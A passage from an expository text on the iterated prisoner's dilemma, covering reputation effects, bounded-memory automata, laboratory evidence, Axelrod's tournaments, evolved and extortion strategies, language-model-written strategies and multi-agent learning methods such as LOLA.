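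1. B can cooperate until A defects, then defect for good. If A really is a tit-for-tat player, B gains 2 points a round, or 200. If not, B loses at most 1. The average is at least 19 points, so B's best strategy must be worth at least that much.
2. A player who copies the other's moves never finishes more than 5 points behind, so a self-interested A who imitates tit for tat gets most of what B gets. The formula that Kreps and colleagues derived, which allows for the worst case at each step, gives A at least 11.6 points.
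3. If A defects while B cooperates, A gains 4 points in that round. But B now knows that A is self-interested, so backward induction applies and A gains nothing more.

A therefore keeps imitating tit for tat. With these payoffs and a 10% chance, by the formula, A is certain to do so while more than 62 rounds remain. That number depends on the strength of B's doubt but not on the length of the match. In a match of 1,000 rounds, both players cooperate for at least the first 937 in any equilibrium that they could not jointly improve on.

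The true number of uncooperative rounds may be far smaller than the formula allows. Kreps and colleagues give an example with slightly different payoffs, in which B is certain that A plays tit for tat. Their formula still allows defections in the last ten rounds, though they would expect only one.

Even if B knows that A is self-interested, A will keep up the imitation if A isn't sure that B knows. B will act as if deceived, because that gives B a higher payoff too.

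But the effect depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player might have this preference, both still defect throughout. If each of them might, cooperating until the last few rounds is one equilibrium, but another has no lasting cooperation.

Andreoni and Miller tested this theory of reputation with human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. The theory implies that a self-interested program has reason to cooperate through most of a long match if some of its possible opponents are reciprocators. A designer who convinced everyone that the program and its opponent both maximise only their own payoffs would remove that reason.

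### Limits on memory

Neyman found another way cooperation can arise in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The players are fully self-interested and know when the match ends, but the complexity of their strategies is limited. Each player is a finite automaton, a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. The strategy "always defect" needs one state, and "grim trigger" needs two.

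Suppose two grim triggers play ten rounds. Either player can gain by changing strategy only if it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10, which earns it 2 more points. Defecting from round 9 gains 2 and then loses 2, and starting earlier is worse. But an automaton needs at least ten states to defect only in the last round. If it has nine or fewer and the other player keeps cooperating, by round 10 it must be back in a state it has already used. It cooperated in that state before, so it cooperates again. Two grim triggers are therefore in equilibrium despite the known end if neither player can have more than nine states.

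Tit for tat is easier to exploit. A five-state automaton that defects every fifth round would earn 31 points against it over ten rounds, one more than it would by always cooperating.

Neyman's theorem covers much larger automata, including some with far more states than the match has rounds. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a later survey by Neyman, states the result for any whole number k and any sufficiently long match of N rounds. If both players' limits on states lie between the kth root of N and N to the power k, some equilibrium gives them within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, that range runs from 100 states to 100 million, though the theorem does not say that 10,000 rounds is long enough.

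However, if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the match, both players defect throughout, as in the usual result. Modern computers reach that size easily, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. An automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ states can carry out any strategy for a 100-round match, and a program needs only 100 bits, about 13 bytes, to represent that many states. Limited memory is therefore unlikely to make a present-day program cooperate in a match of ordinary length, although a program with ample memory may still reason badly about the end of the match.

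### How people respond to the horizon

In laboratory versions of the game with an unknown end, a random draw after each round decides whether the pair continues. When a match ends, the subjects start another with new partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers that used this design or one-shot games, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a match for various payoffs, including the equivalent of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

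| Continuation probability | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to the continuation probability, but experienced players respond strongly. This probably explains why the earliest experiments, in which people played only one match under each condition, found a weak effect. Most of the subjects came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own studies, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

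Cooperation also depends on the equilibrium threshold. By the fifteenth match, only 17% of subjects cooperated in the first round when steady cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could, 53% did, so nearly half still defected.

Much of the variation in cooperation above the threshold comes from the risk of meeting a defector. One small experiment with 20 subjects used payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −15, with a continuation probability of 0.75. The threshold is still 1/2, because it does not depend on the payoff for cooperating with a defector, but the −15 raised the break-even belief from 20% to 80%. By the seventh match, at most 5% of subjects cooperated in the first round. Across the pooled data, cooperation was high only where it was worthwhile even for people who were quite unsure that their partners would cooperate.

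These results are relevant to the dispute about whether risk affects cooperation. Gächter and colleagues found no detectable effect of risk in one-shot games, where defecting is better whatever a player expects the other to do. In a repeated match, cooperating can be better depending on what the player expects, so risk has a clearer role.

In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, subjects cooperated more when the end was random than when they knew the number of rounds, even though the matches had the same expected length. The evidence from other games is less consistent. In one comparison, average contributions to a shared fund did not differ between random and known ends, though they fell more sharply towards a known end.

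Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked more closely at games whose length is known to the players. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, then ran their own with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each match. The experiment used "easy" and "difficult" payoffs. On a scale where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, the easy payoffs gave 5 to a player who defected against a cooperator (T) and −1.8 to the cooperator (S), while the difficult payoffs gave 8 and −4.7.

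First-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% in the easy eight-round matches and fell to about 20% in the difficult four-round ones, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of them.

Longer matches seem to encourage cooperation because there is more to gain from it, while the loss from trusting a defector stays the same. Another common explanation is that people struggle to reason back through so many rounds. To test this, the researchers chose payoffs for the other two conditions that put the break-even belief at about 40% in both the easy four-round matches and the difficult eight-round ones. If the number of steps mattered most, people should have cooperated more over eight rounds, but first-round cooperation was much the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%.

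Experience slowly pushed people towards backward induction. Most learned to cooperate until a round they had chosen, or until their partner defected, and then to defect. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so cooperation gradually ended earlier. In the easy eight-round matches, it ended roughly one round earlier for every ten matches played. People also became less likely to defect at the start, so average cooperation could rise even while it was ending earlier.

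Embrey and colleagues then fitted a model of learning to each student and simulated 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after long experience, though it kept falling slowly. In the other three conditions it soon fell below 10%. When they gave the simulated students from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches, so the payoffs rather than the students' way of learning explained most of the difference. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, and also found that some cooperation could survive for long periods before eventually dying out.

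## Searching for a strategy against known opponents

The best strategy for repeated play depends on the opponent, so a designer who knows which opponents a program will meet can treat the choice of strategy as an optimisation problem. The usual search has four steps:

1. Encode a strategy as a string of letters or numbers that a computer can alter.
2. Score it by playing it against every opponent and averaging its payoff.
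3. Vary the better strategies by changing parts at random or combining parts of two.
4. Keep the best and repeat.

Such a search counts only the program's own payoff, but it can produce either a defector or a cooperator, depending on the opponents. In a 200-round match against tit for tat, always defect earns 204 points, while tit for tat earns 600. Against a player who always cooperates, always defect earns 1,000 and tit for tat still earns 600. If half of the opponents always cooperate and the other half play tit for tat, always defect averages 602 points, slightly more than tit for tat's 600. If fewer than half always cooperate, tit for tat does better.

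### Axelrod's tournaments

In the first well-known search, people devised the strategies themselves. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the iterated game with the standard payoffs. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked them by average payoff, and the winner was tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit for tat also won.

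Players in the second tournament did not know how long a match would last. Axelrod set the chance of stopping after each round at 0.346% and used it to draw five match lengths, which averaged 151 rounds. The chance of another round was therefore far above the 2/3 required for tit for tat to deter defection.

Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won overall because its matches usually went well for both players, earning it close to 3 points a round against most opponents. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to beat its opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

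Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the 63 original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat averaged 2.88 points a round and won 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. An entry by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won 31%. It mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile. The program that originally came second fell to twelfth after the researchers fixed a bug in its code.

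Tit for tat also benefited from the other entrants. Many of the programmers had read about its first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate with it, and players cooperated in 75% of all moves. Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to the original 63, in every possible combination from a pool of 209. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer and between 61% and 75% of those with two to four.

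It was less robust to noise, a small chance that a player's move is the opposite of what the strategy chose. With 1% noise, average cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program overtook tit for tat but came only tenth. That test is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer* (this is not the Rapoport who submitted tit for tat). They also found that tit for tat's success depends on the design of the tournament, the measure of success and the particular payoffs. The tournaments are good evidence that a program can earn a lot without ever beating an opponent, but weaker evidence that tit for tat is the program to choose.

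### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

In 1987 Axelrod used a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection, to search for strategies. His strategies remembered the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible histories. A string of 64 letters, each C or D, gives a move for every history. Six more letters supplied an imaginary history for the opening rounds. The 70 letters allow 2⁷⁰ strategies, about a billion trillion, far too many to test one by one.

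Axelrod started with 20 random strings and played each against eight programs that represented the entrants in the second tournament. Strings that scored well had more offspring. Each child took part of its string from one parent and the rest from another, and a few letters changed at random. Axelrod repeated this for 50 generations and ran the whole process 40 times.

Most runs ended with strategies that behaved much like tit for tat, even though nobody had designed the starting strings. They kept up mutual cooperation, retaliated when the opponent defected, and returned to cooperation afterwards. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy scored well above tit for tat. These strategies defected in the first round, used the reply to identify the opponent, exploited the one that could be exploited, and established cooperation with the rest. Their success depended on the eight representatives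 they played against. Against grim trigger, a single opening defection would have ruled out all later cooperation.

Axelrod also let the evolving strategies play each other. Cooperation fell at first, because random strategies rarely reward it, and then rose as strategies that returned cooperation met each other often enough to do well.

### Training against a large library

Thirty years later, researchers repeated the exercise with many more opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used an open-source library that collects strategies from the scientific literature and from volunteers. They trained several kinds of program:

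- **Lookup tables** list a move for each situation. The best one used the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Six moves with two possibilities each make 2⁶ = 64 situations.
- **Probabilistic lookup tables** give a chance of cooperating in each situation. In one with 64 entries, training set 52 of them to exactly 0 or 1.
- **Finite state machines** are the automata that Neyman studied. The largest had 16 states, two of which it never used.
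- **Hidden Markov models** are similar, but choose both their moves and their next states at random, with probabilities set by training.
- **Neural networks** combined 17 facts about the match, such as recent moves and total defections, in a single layer of as few as five units.

For most of these, the researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm for 500 generations, with 40 candidates in each generation, of which 10 survived. They trained the probabilistic tables with a particle swarm, in which many candidate settings move gradually towards the best ones found so far. The main objective was the program's own average payoff.

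They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Players did not know how long a match would last, and the researchers left out strategies that used the length to defect at the end. The trained programs took the first 11 places. The table compares some of them with DBS, the best strategy designed by a person, and with always defect. A dash means the strategy was not among the top 15 scorers.

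| Strategy | Average payoff per round | Matches won, out of 175 | Average payoff with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved lookup table | 2.955 | 48 | – |
| Evolved hidden Markov model | 2.954 | 41 | 2.392 |
| Evolved 16-state machine | 2.952 | 57 | 2.375 |
| Evolved five-unit neural network | 2.912 | 43 | 2.410 |
| The same kind of network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 34 | 2.534 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 32 | 2.573 |
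| Always defect | – | 162 | – |

Always defect won about 162 of its 175 matches but did not finish among the top 15 scorers, because most of those wins earned few points. Beating tit for tat by 204 to 199 earns about 1 point a round, while a 600–600 draw earns 3.

The evolved lookup table won only 48 matches because it drew so many. The best programs never defected first, so they cooperated throughout with every other player that never defected first. They gained their advantage by quickly punishing, and sometimes exploiting, weaker programs that tried defecting. Tit for tat never won a match or a tournament here.

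Although the researchers had not rewarded cooperation, it emerged from maximising each program's own payoff against opponents, many of which retaliate. Harper and colleagues suggest that training on relative score might have produced more exploitative strategies.

The first three programs in the table are practically tied, so the type of program mattered less than the training. The researchers tested the programs on largely the same opponents they had trained them on, although the library had gained a few since training, including DBS. The results therefore show how well a search can fit programs to known opponents, but are much weaker evidence of how the programs would do against unfamiliar ones. The researchers note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

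### Noise, short matches and other fields

Adding 5% noise disrupted cooperation among the leading programs. Even the winner, DBS, which is designed to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones, averaged only 2.57. Two programs trained with noise came next. The evolved lookup table dropped out of the top 15. It uses only the opening and the last two rounds, which makes it hard to distinguish an accident from a probe, an apology or a justified retaliation. A neural network that counts total defections, or a machine with many states, has more information to use.

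Noise also weakened the contrast between winning matches and scoring well. One version of tit for tat, which defects for ever once its opponent has defected twice in a row, won about 155 matches and still came ninth by score.

The length of the match mattered too. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. In the standard tournaments, where every match had the same number of rounds, 10 of the 15 best strategies were programs trained by Harper and colleagues, and the best of these typically finished in the top 1%. Tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down.

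Other tournaments ended each match at random, with a chance of stopping after each round that varied between tournaments from 0 to 1. Always defect had the second-best typical rank of all 195 strategies in these tournaments. Trained programs and grim trigger were again among the best when the chance of stopping was below about 10%, but defectors did best above that. Steady cooperation remains an equilibrium up to a 50% chance of stopping, so defectors probably took the lead at 10% because many strategies in the library retaliate late or not at all, and a short match leaves little time for those that do.

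Further searches have brought only small gains on the same library. In *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, Vincent and Fryer (2021) wrote a ten-state machine by hand, and it came 35th among the faster strategies. Evolving it for 500 generations produced a machine with only six usable states that scored 2.878, compared with 2.876 for the lookup table. In 2025, Knight and colleagues ran a 272-strategy tournament that combined the library with Axelrod's original entrants. The lookup table still came first, with 2.802, and the highest of the original entrants was Borufsen's program, in 16th place.

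Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) concluded in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* that no strategy yet performs well across diverse settings. A designer who is unsure about the noise, the match length or the opponents therefore can't simply pick the winner of a past tournament.

### Programs that recognise their own kind

A search can also reward a strategy for spreading through a population. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained strategies this way in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, letting successful strategies replace others. Some evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets a strategy recognise copies of itself, cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. The strategies that best resisted invaders used handshakes, while the best invaders were trained to maximise their own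 total payoff.

People have used the same trick on purpose. In a 2004 tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise the scores of a few. The team's programs took the top three places. Most of the 60 gave up their own points for a teammate, so they were not self-interested agents. The tournament ranked programs individually, but the team was the agent maximising its result.

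### Extortion strategies

All of these searches take the opponent's strategy as fixed. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can control the relation between the two scores whatever the opponent does. They note that people had generally assumed no simple strategy could enforce an unfair share of the rewards.

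Their strategies need to remember only the previous round. Suppose A cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only A cooperated, 7/26 after only B cooperated, and 0 after both defected. The table gives the change in A's chance of cooperating from one round to the next, counting the previous round's chance as 1 if A cooperated and 0 if A defected. A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

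| Previous round | A's chance of cooperating now | Change | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus − 3 × B's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof takes three steps.

1. Over a long match, the changes average zero. A cannot switch from cooperating to defecting twice without switching back in between, so the two kinds of switch balance out.
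2. In every row, the last column is 26 times the change. The average of the last column must therefore also be zero.
3. So A's average surplus is exactly three times B's. Nothing in the argument depends on how B plays.

This version follows the elementary proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). Press and Dyson's own proof used determinants, a tool from matrix algebra, so researchers call the family zero-determinant strategies. An extortion strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that fixes its player's surplus at a multiple greater than 1 of the other player's surplus.

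To build one, a designer chooses the factor, fills in the last column and divides by a number large enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. With a factor of 3, any number from 13 upwards works. With a factor of 1, the last column is 0, −5, 5 and 0, and dividing by 5 gives the cooperation probabilities of tit for tat, which are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Tit for tat ensures that both players get the same average payoff.

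Other strategies in this family fix the opponent's payoff. If A cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes, B averages exactly 2 points a round whatever B does. The same proof applies, because each change is a quarter of the difference between 2 and B's payoff.

### What extortion earns

If B always cooperates with the factor-3 extortioner, only the first and third rows of the table occur. Their values, −4 and 7, average zero only if both players cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and A defects alone in the other 4/11.

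- A averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73.
- B averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91.

A's surplus is 30/11, three times B's surplus of 10/11. A earns more than it would from mutual cooperation and B earns much less. But B can't do better by changing strategy, because always cooperating gives it the highest payoff it can get against A. If B always defects, both players end up with 1, and any reply that raises B's payoff raises A's surplus three times as fast as B's. A self-interested B that treats A's strategy as fixed will therefore always cooperate.

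The extortioner does much worse against players that don't give in. The table shows long-run averages and what each opponent earns when it plays a copy of itself.

| Opponent | Extortioner gets | Opponent gets | Opponent gets against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
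| The same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two extortioners play each other, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player averages 1. They end up in mutual defection and stay there, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected. The same thing happens when an extortioner plays tit for tat, which forces equal payoffs.

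Extortion was no more successful than always defecting in the large tournaments. In the tournament run by Harper and colleagues, a factor-4 extortioner won about 151 of its 175 matches but, like always defect, did not finish in the top 15 by score.

### Why extortion does not take over a population

Press and Dyson's title refers to dominating any "evolutionary opponent", which raised the question of whether extortion would evolve. To answer it, biologists simulated populations in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. A successful strategy soon meets many copies of itself, but extortioners earn almost nothing from one another.

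When every player uses factor-3 extortion, each gets 1, and a newcomer that always cooperates gets 1.91 and spreads. An extortioner also spreads when it enters a population of unconditional cooperators, because it gets 3.73 while they get 3. The two strategies balance when 4/9 of the population are extortioners, and everyone then averages about 2.5. A player who always defects would average 3.2 in that mixture, so the balance does not last once defectors appear.

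Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members could use any strategy with a one-round memory. In their simplified prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up a fixed amount and the other player gains a larger one. Selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of roughly ten players or fewer, where lowering a rival's score is almost as useful as raising one's own. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift did best, and average payoffs were higher.

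Extortion still helped the larger populations move from defection to cooperation. It does as well as always defect in a population of defectors, so it can spread there by chance, and it rewards anyone who starts to cooperate. Once it has displaced the defectors, win-stay lose-shift can replace it. Tit for tat can also help a population leave mutual defection in this way.

Hilbe and colleagues report that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, who studied the standard payoffs, also found that zero-determinant strategies do not prevail in large populations. Adami and Hintze also considered players that extort only opponents without a recognisable tag. Like programs with handshakes, such a player avoids losing points when it meets its own kind.

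Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin drew attention to generous strategies, which use the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. A generous player accepts a larger share of the shortfall below 3, instead of claiming a larger share of the gains above 1. One such strategy cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes, which makes its own shortfall twice its opponent's. It averages 0.78 against always defect, which gets 1.89, but it gets 3 against a copy of itself. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, strategies of this type did as well as win-stay lose-shift. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, the strategy with the probabilities above came first and tit for tat came fourth.

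These models assume a single population. If the two sides come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living in them, extortioners need not meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that the population that adapts more slowly can then do better than the other, because the faster side keeps adjusting to the slower side's strategy and learns to cooperate. In one simulation, the slower side ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. How fast each side adapts also matters when two learning programs train together.

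People can be the faster side. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a machine, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with average payoffs above the equivalent of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. A machine that uses extortion can therefore do well against people who expect it never to change, though it would earn only 1 against a copy of itself.

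### Strategies written by language models

Another way to find a strategy is to ask a large language model for one. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had two models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write strategies in ordinary language. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code. One advantage is that a person can read and test the program before using it.

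The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each. They tried three kinds of prompt. The first described the game plainly, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer, and the third disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with the standard payoffs. In half the tests, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

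To see which attitude would spread, they simulated populations of 12 players, all using strategies from the same model and prompt:

1. Each player has an attitude, and draws one of the 25 strategies with that attitude for each match.
2. Everyone plays everyone else.
3. The simulation copies one player, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random.
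4. This continues until all 12 have the same attitude.

If no attitude had an advantage, each would take over in a share of runs equal to its share of the starting players. Aggressive players would then take over in 33% of runs that start with four players of each attitude, and in 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and increased the runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table shows how often aggressive players took over with the plain prompt.

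| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

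Aggression was at a disadvantage for every model when the population started balanced and there was no noise, and the same was true under the other two prompts. Aggressive strategies earned less. ChatGPT-4o's averaged 2.09 against cooperative strategies and 1.81 against each other, while its cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 against each other. Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved much alike, generally opening with cooperation and then playing something close to tit for tat, so most of an aggressive player's opponents in the balanced population would retaliate.

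Starting with enough aggressive players could remove that disadvantage. Against ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies, its cooperative ones earned 1.55 a round, while another aggressive player would earn 1.81. In a population with eight aggressive players, players of all three attitudes average about 1.94. Aggression then took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly the share expected by chance. With more than eight aggressive players, aggression would have had the advantage, even though an entirely aggressive population earns far less than a cooperative one.

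Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in most conditions, partly because accidental defections start cycles of retaliation between otherwise cooperative players. When two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies met, noise reduced their average payoff from 2.99 to 2.07. The average for its aggressive strategies, which cooperated little even without noise, fell only from 1.56 to 1.51. Willis and colleagues also suggest that noise makes retaliation harder to justify, because deliberate defections can look like accidents.

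Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy also helped aggressive strategies. With this prompt, aggressive takeovers by Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies rose from 2% to 23% with an equal start, and from 12% to 59% with an aggressive majority at the start. The rewritten aggressive strategies did better by cooperating more, which raised payoffs on both sides, so their success didn't mean a return to constant mutual defection. Two of them averaged 2.43 against each other, compared with 1.00 before.

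Results differed widely between companies' models, and Google's two models also differed considerably from each other. With an aggressive majority, noise and the disguised prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 77% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies took over in 70% of runs from an equal start when the model had revised them. These gaps are hard to interpret because each of the newer models coded its own strategies, so a poor result could reflect a coding mistake rather than a hostile plan. Each model's strategies also played only against one another, so the figures do not show what would happen if Gemini's programs met GPT's.

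The language models based these strategies on what they had learned about the game from text, where tit for tat is famous, rather than searching by trial and error. The people who entered Axelrod's second tournament were in a similar position, and both groups produced a field of strategies in which reciprocity does well.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that this advantage shrinks in larger groups. They asked three smaller recent models for "collective" and "selfish" strategies in games with many players. In one of these, the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a fund. The fund doubles and everyone shares it equally, so in a group of n players a contributor gets back only 2/n of each point. Players know how many others contributed in the previous round, but not which ones.

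The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows results for the public goods game and a second game in which players harvest a shared resource that regrows. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible and 100% is the highest.

| | Public goods, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Shared resource, groups of 4 | Shared resource, groups of 64 |
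|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users choosing collective strategies | 40% | 11% | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 4% | 91% | 15% |

In a two-player match, a defector loses 4 points a round when the other player stops cooperating, because it gets 1 instead of 5. In the public goods game, when one player stops contributing, each of the others loses half a point in a group of 4 and about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Contributors and free riders lose the same amount, so retaliation gives a selfish player almost no reason to change. Small groups have another advantage because, by chance, some consist entirely of collective players, whose high payoffs lead other users to copy them.

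## Training agents that learn from each other

When two agents train together, each one's best reply keeps changing as the other learns. In the simplest training method, naive learning, each agent treats the other as fixed, estimates which small change to its own strategy would raise its own payoff, makes that change and repeats. Two naive learners often end up in mutual defection, even in repeated games where cooperation is an equilibrium that would give both a higher payoff.

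### How naive learners slide into defection

Suppose A and B play single games, and A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. A's average payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q)

If q stays fixed, A's payoff changes with p at a rate of −(1 + q). This slope is between −2 and −1 whatever B does, so a learner that follows it always lowers p. B's slope is −(1 + p), so B always lowers q. In the table, both probabilities start at 1/2 and change by a tenth of their slope at each step.

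| Step | Chance that each cooperates | Slope | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −1.35 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −1.22 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −1.09 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Both players' payoffs fall at every step, even though each player's change would have raised its own payoff if the other had not changed. In the first step, A gains about 0.23 points from its own change but loses about 0.55 because B changes too.

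If the two probabilities were always equal, each player's payoff would be 1 + 3p − p², which rises with p up to full cooperation. A naive learner doesn't follow that slope, because its calculation holds q fixed. This applies even in self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of itself, as long as the training credits each player only for the effects of its own moves.

### Missing the cooperative equilibrium

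Cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of the iterated game, as the folk theorem allows. Two learners may reach either one, depending on where they start.

Suppose a point in the next round counts for 0.9 of a point now, and A cooperates at random half the time. B reciprocates a little, cooperating 70% of the time after A cooperates and 30% of the time after A defects.

1. B cooperates half the time on average, so cooperating costs A 1.5 points in the current round.
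2. It also makes B 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. B's cooperation is worth 3.5 points to A on average, so this is worth 1.4 points then, or 1.26 now.
3. The gain is smaller than the cost, so A learns to cooperate less.

A gains from cooperating only if B's two probabilities differ by more than about 48 percentage points. Agents that start with random strategies seldom reciprocate that strongly, so both can learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy slightly.

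Sandholm and Crites (1996) reported early experiments on this problem in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each move in each situation. After a move, the learner shifts its estimate for that move towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next move. It usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes tries the other one.

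All the Q-learners in the study learned to play optimally against tit for tat, whose rule never changes. They had more trouble against another Q-learner, because its behaviour kept changing as it learned too. The learners that did best remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in tables rather than neural networks, and kept experimenting for longer. Later papers often cite the study as showing that naive learners converge on always defect. The study's own summary makes a weaker claim, that learners had difficulty against each other and that some designs did better than others.

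### Taking the other player's learning into account

An agent can do better if it anticipates how its own behaviour will change what the other player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known method, LOLA. A naive learner maximises its payoff against B's current strategy. A LOLA learner maximises its payoff against the strategy B will have after one more step of naive learning. This adds a term to A's slope:

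A's slope = naive slope + (A's gain from a change in B's strategy) × (effect of A's strategy on B's slope) × (size of B's learning step)

In a one-shot game, the extra term pushes A further toward defection. B's slope is −(1 + p), so the more A cooperates, the faster B learns to defect. The term can promote cooperation only if A's moves can depend on B's earlier moves.

Now suppose that B cooperates at random in half the rounds of a long match. A cooperates with one probability after B cooperates and another after B defects, and both probabilities start at 1/2. The table shows how A's strategy changes if B's learning step is 0.1 and later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

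| A's chance of cooperating | Naive slope | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After B cooperated | −0.75 | 3.5 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.05 | 0.30 |
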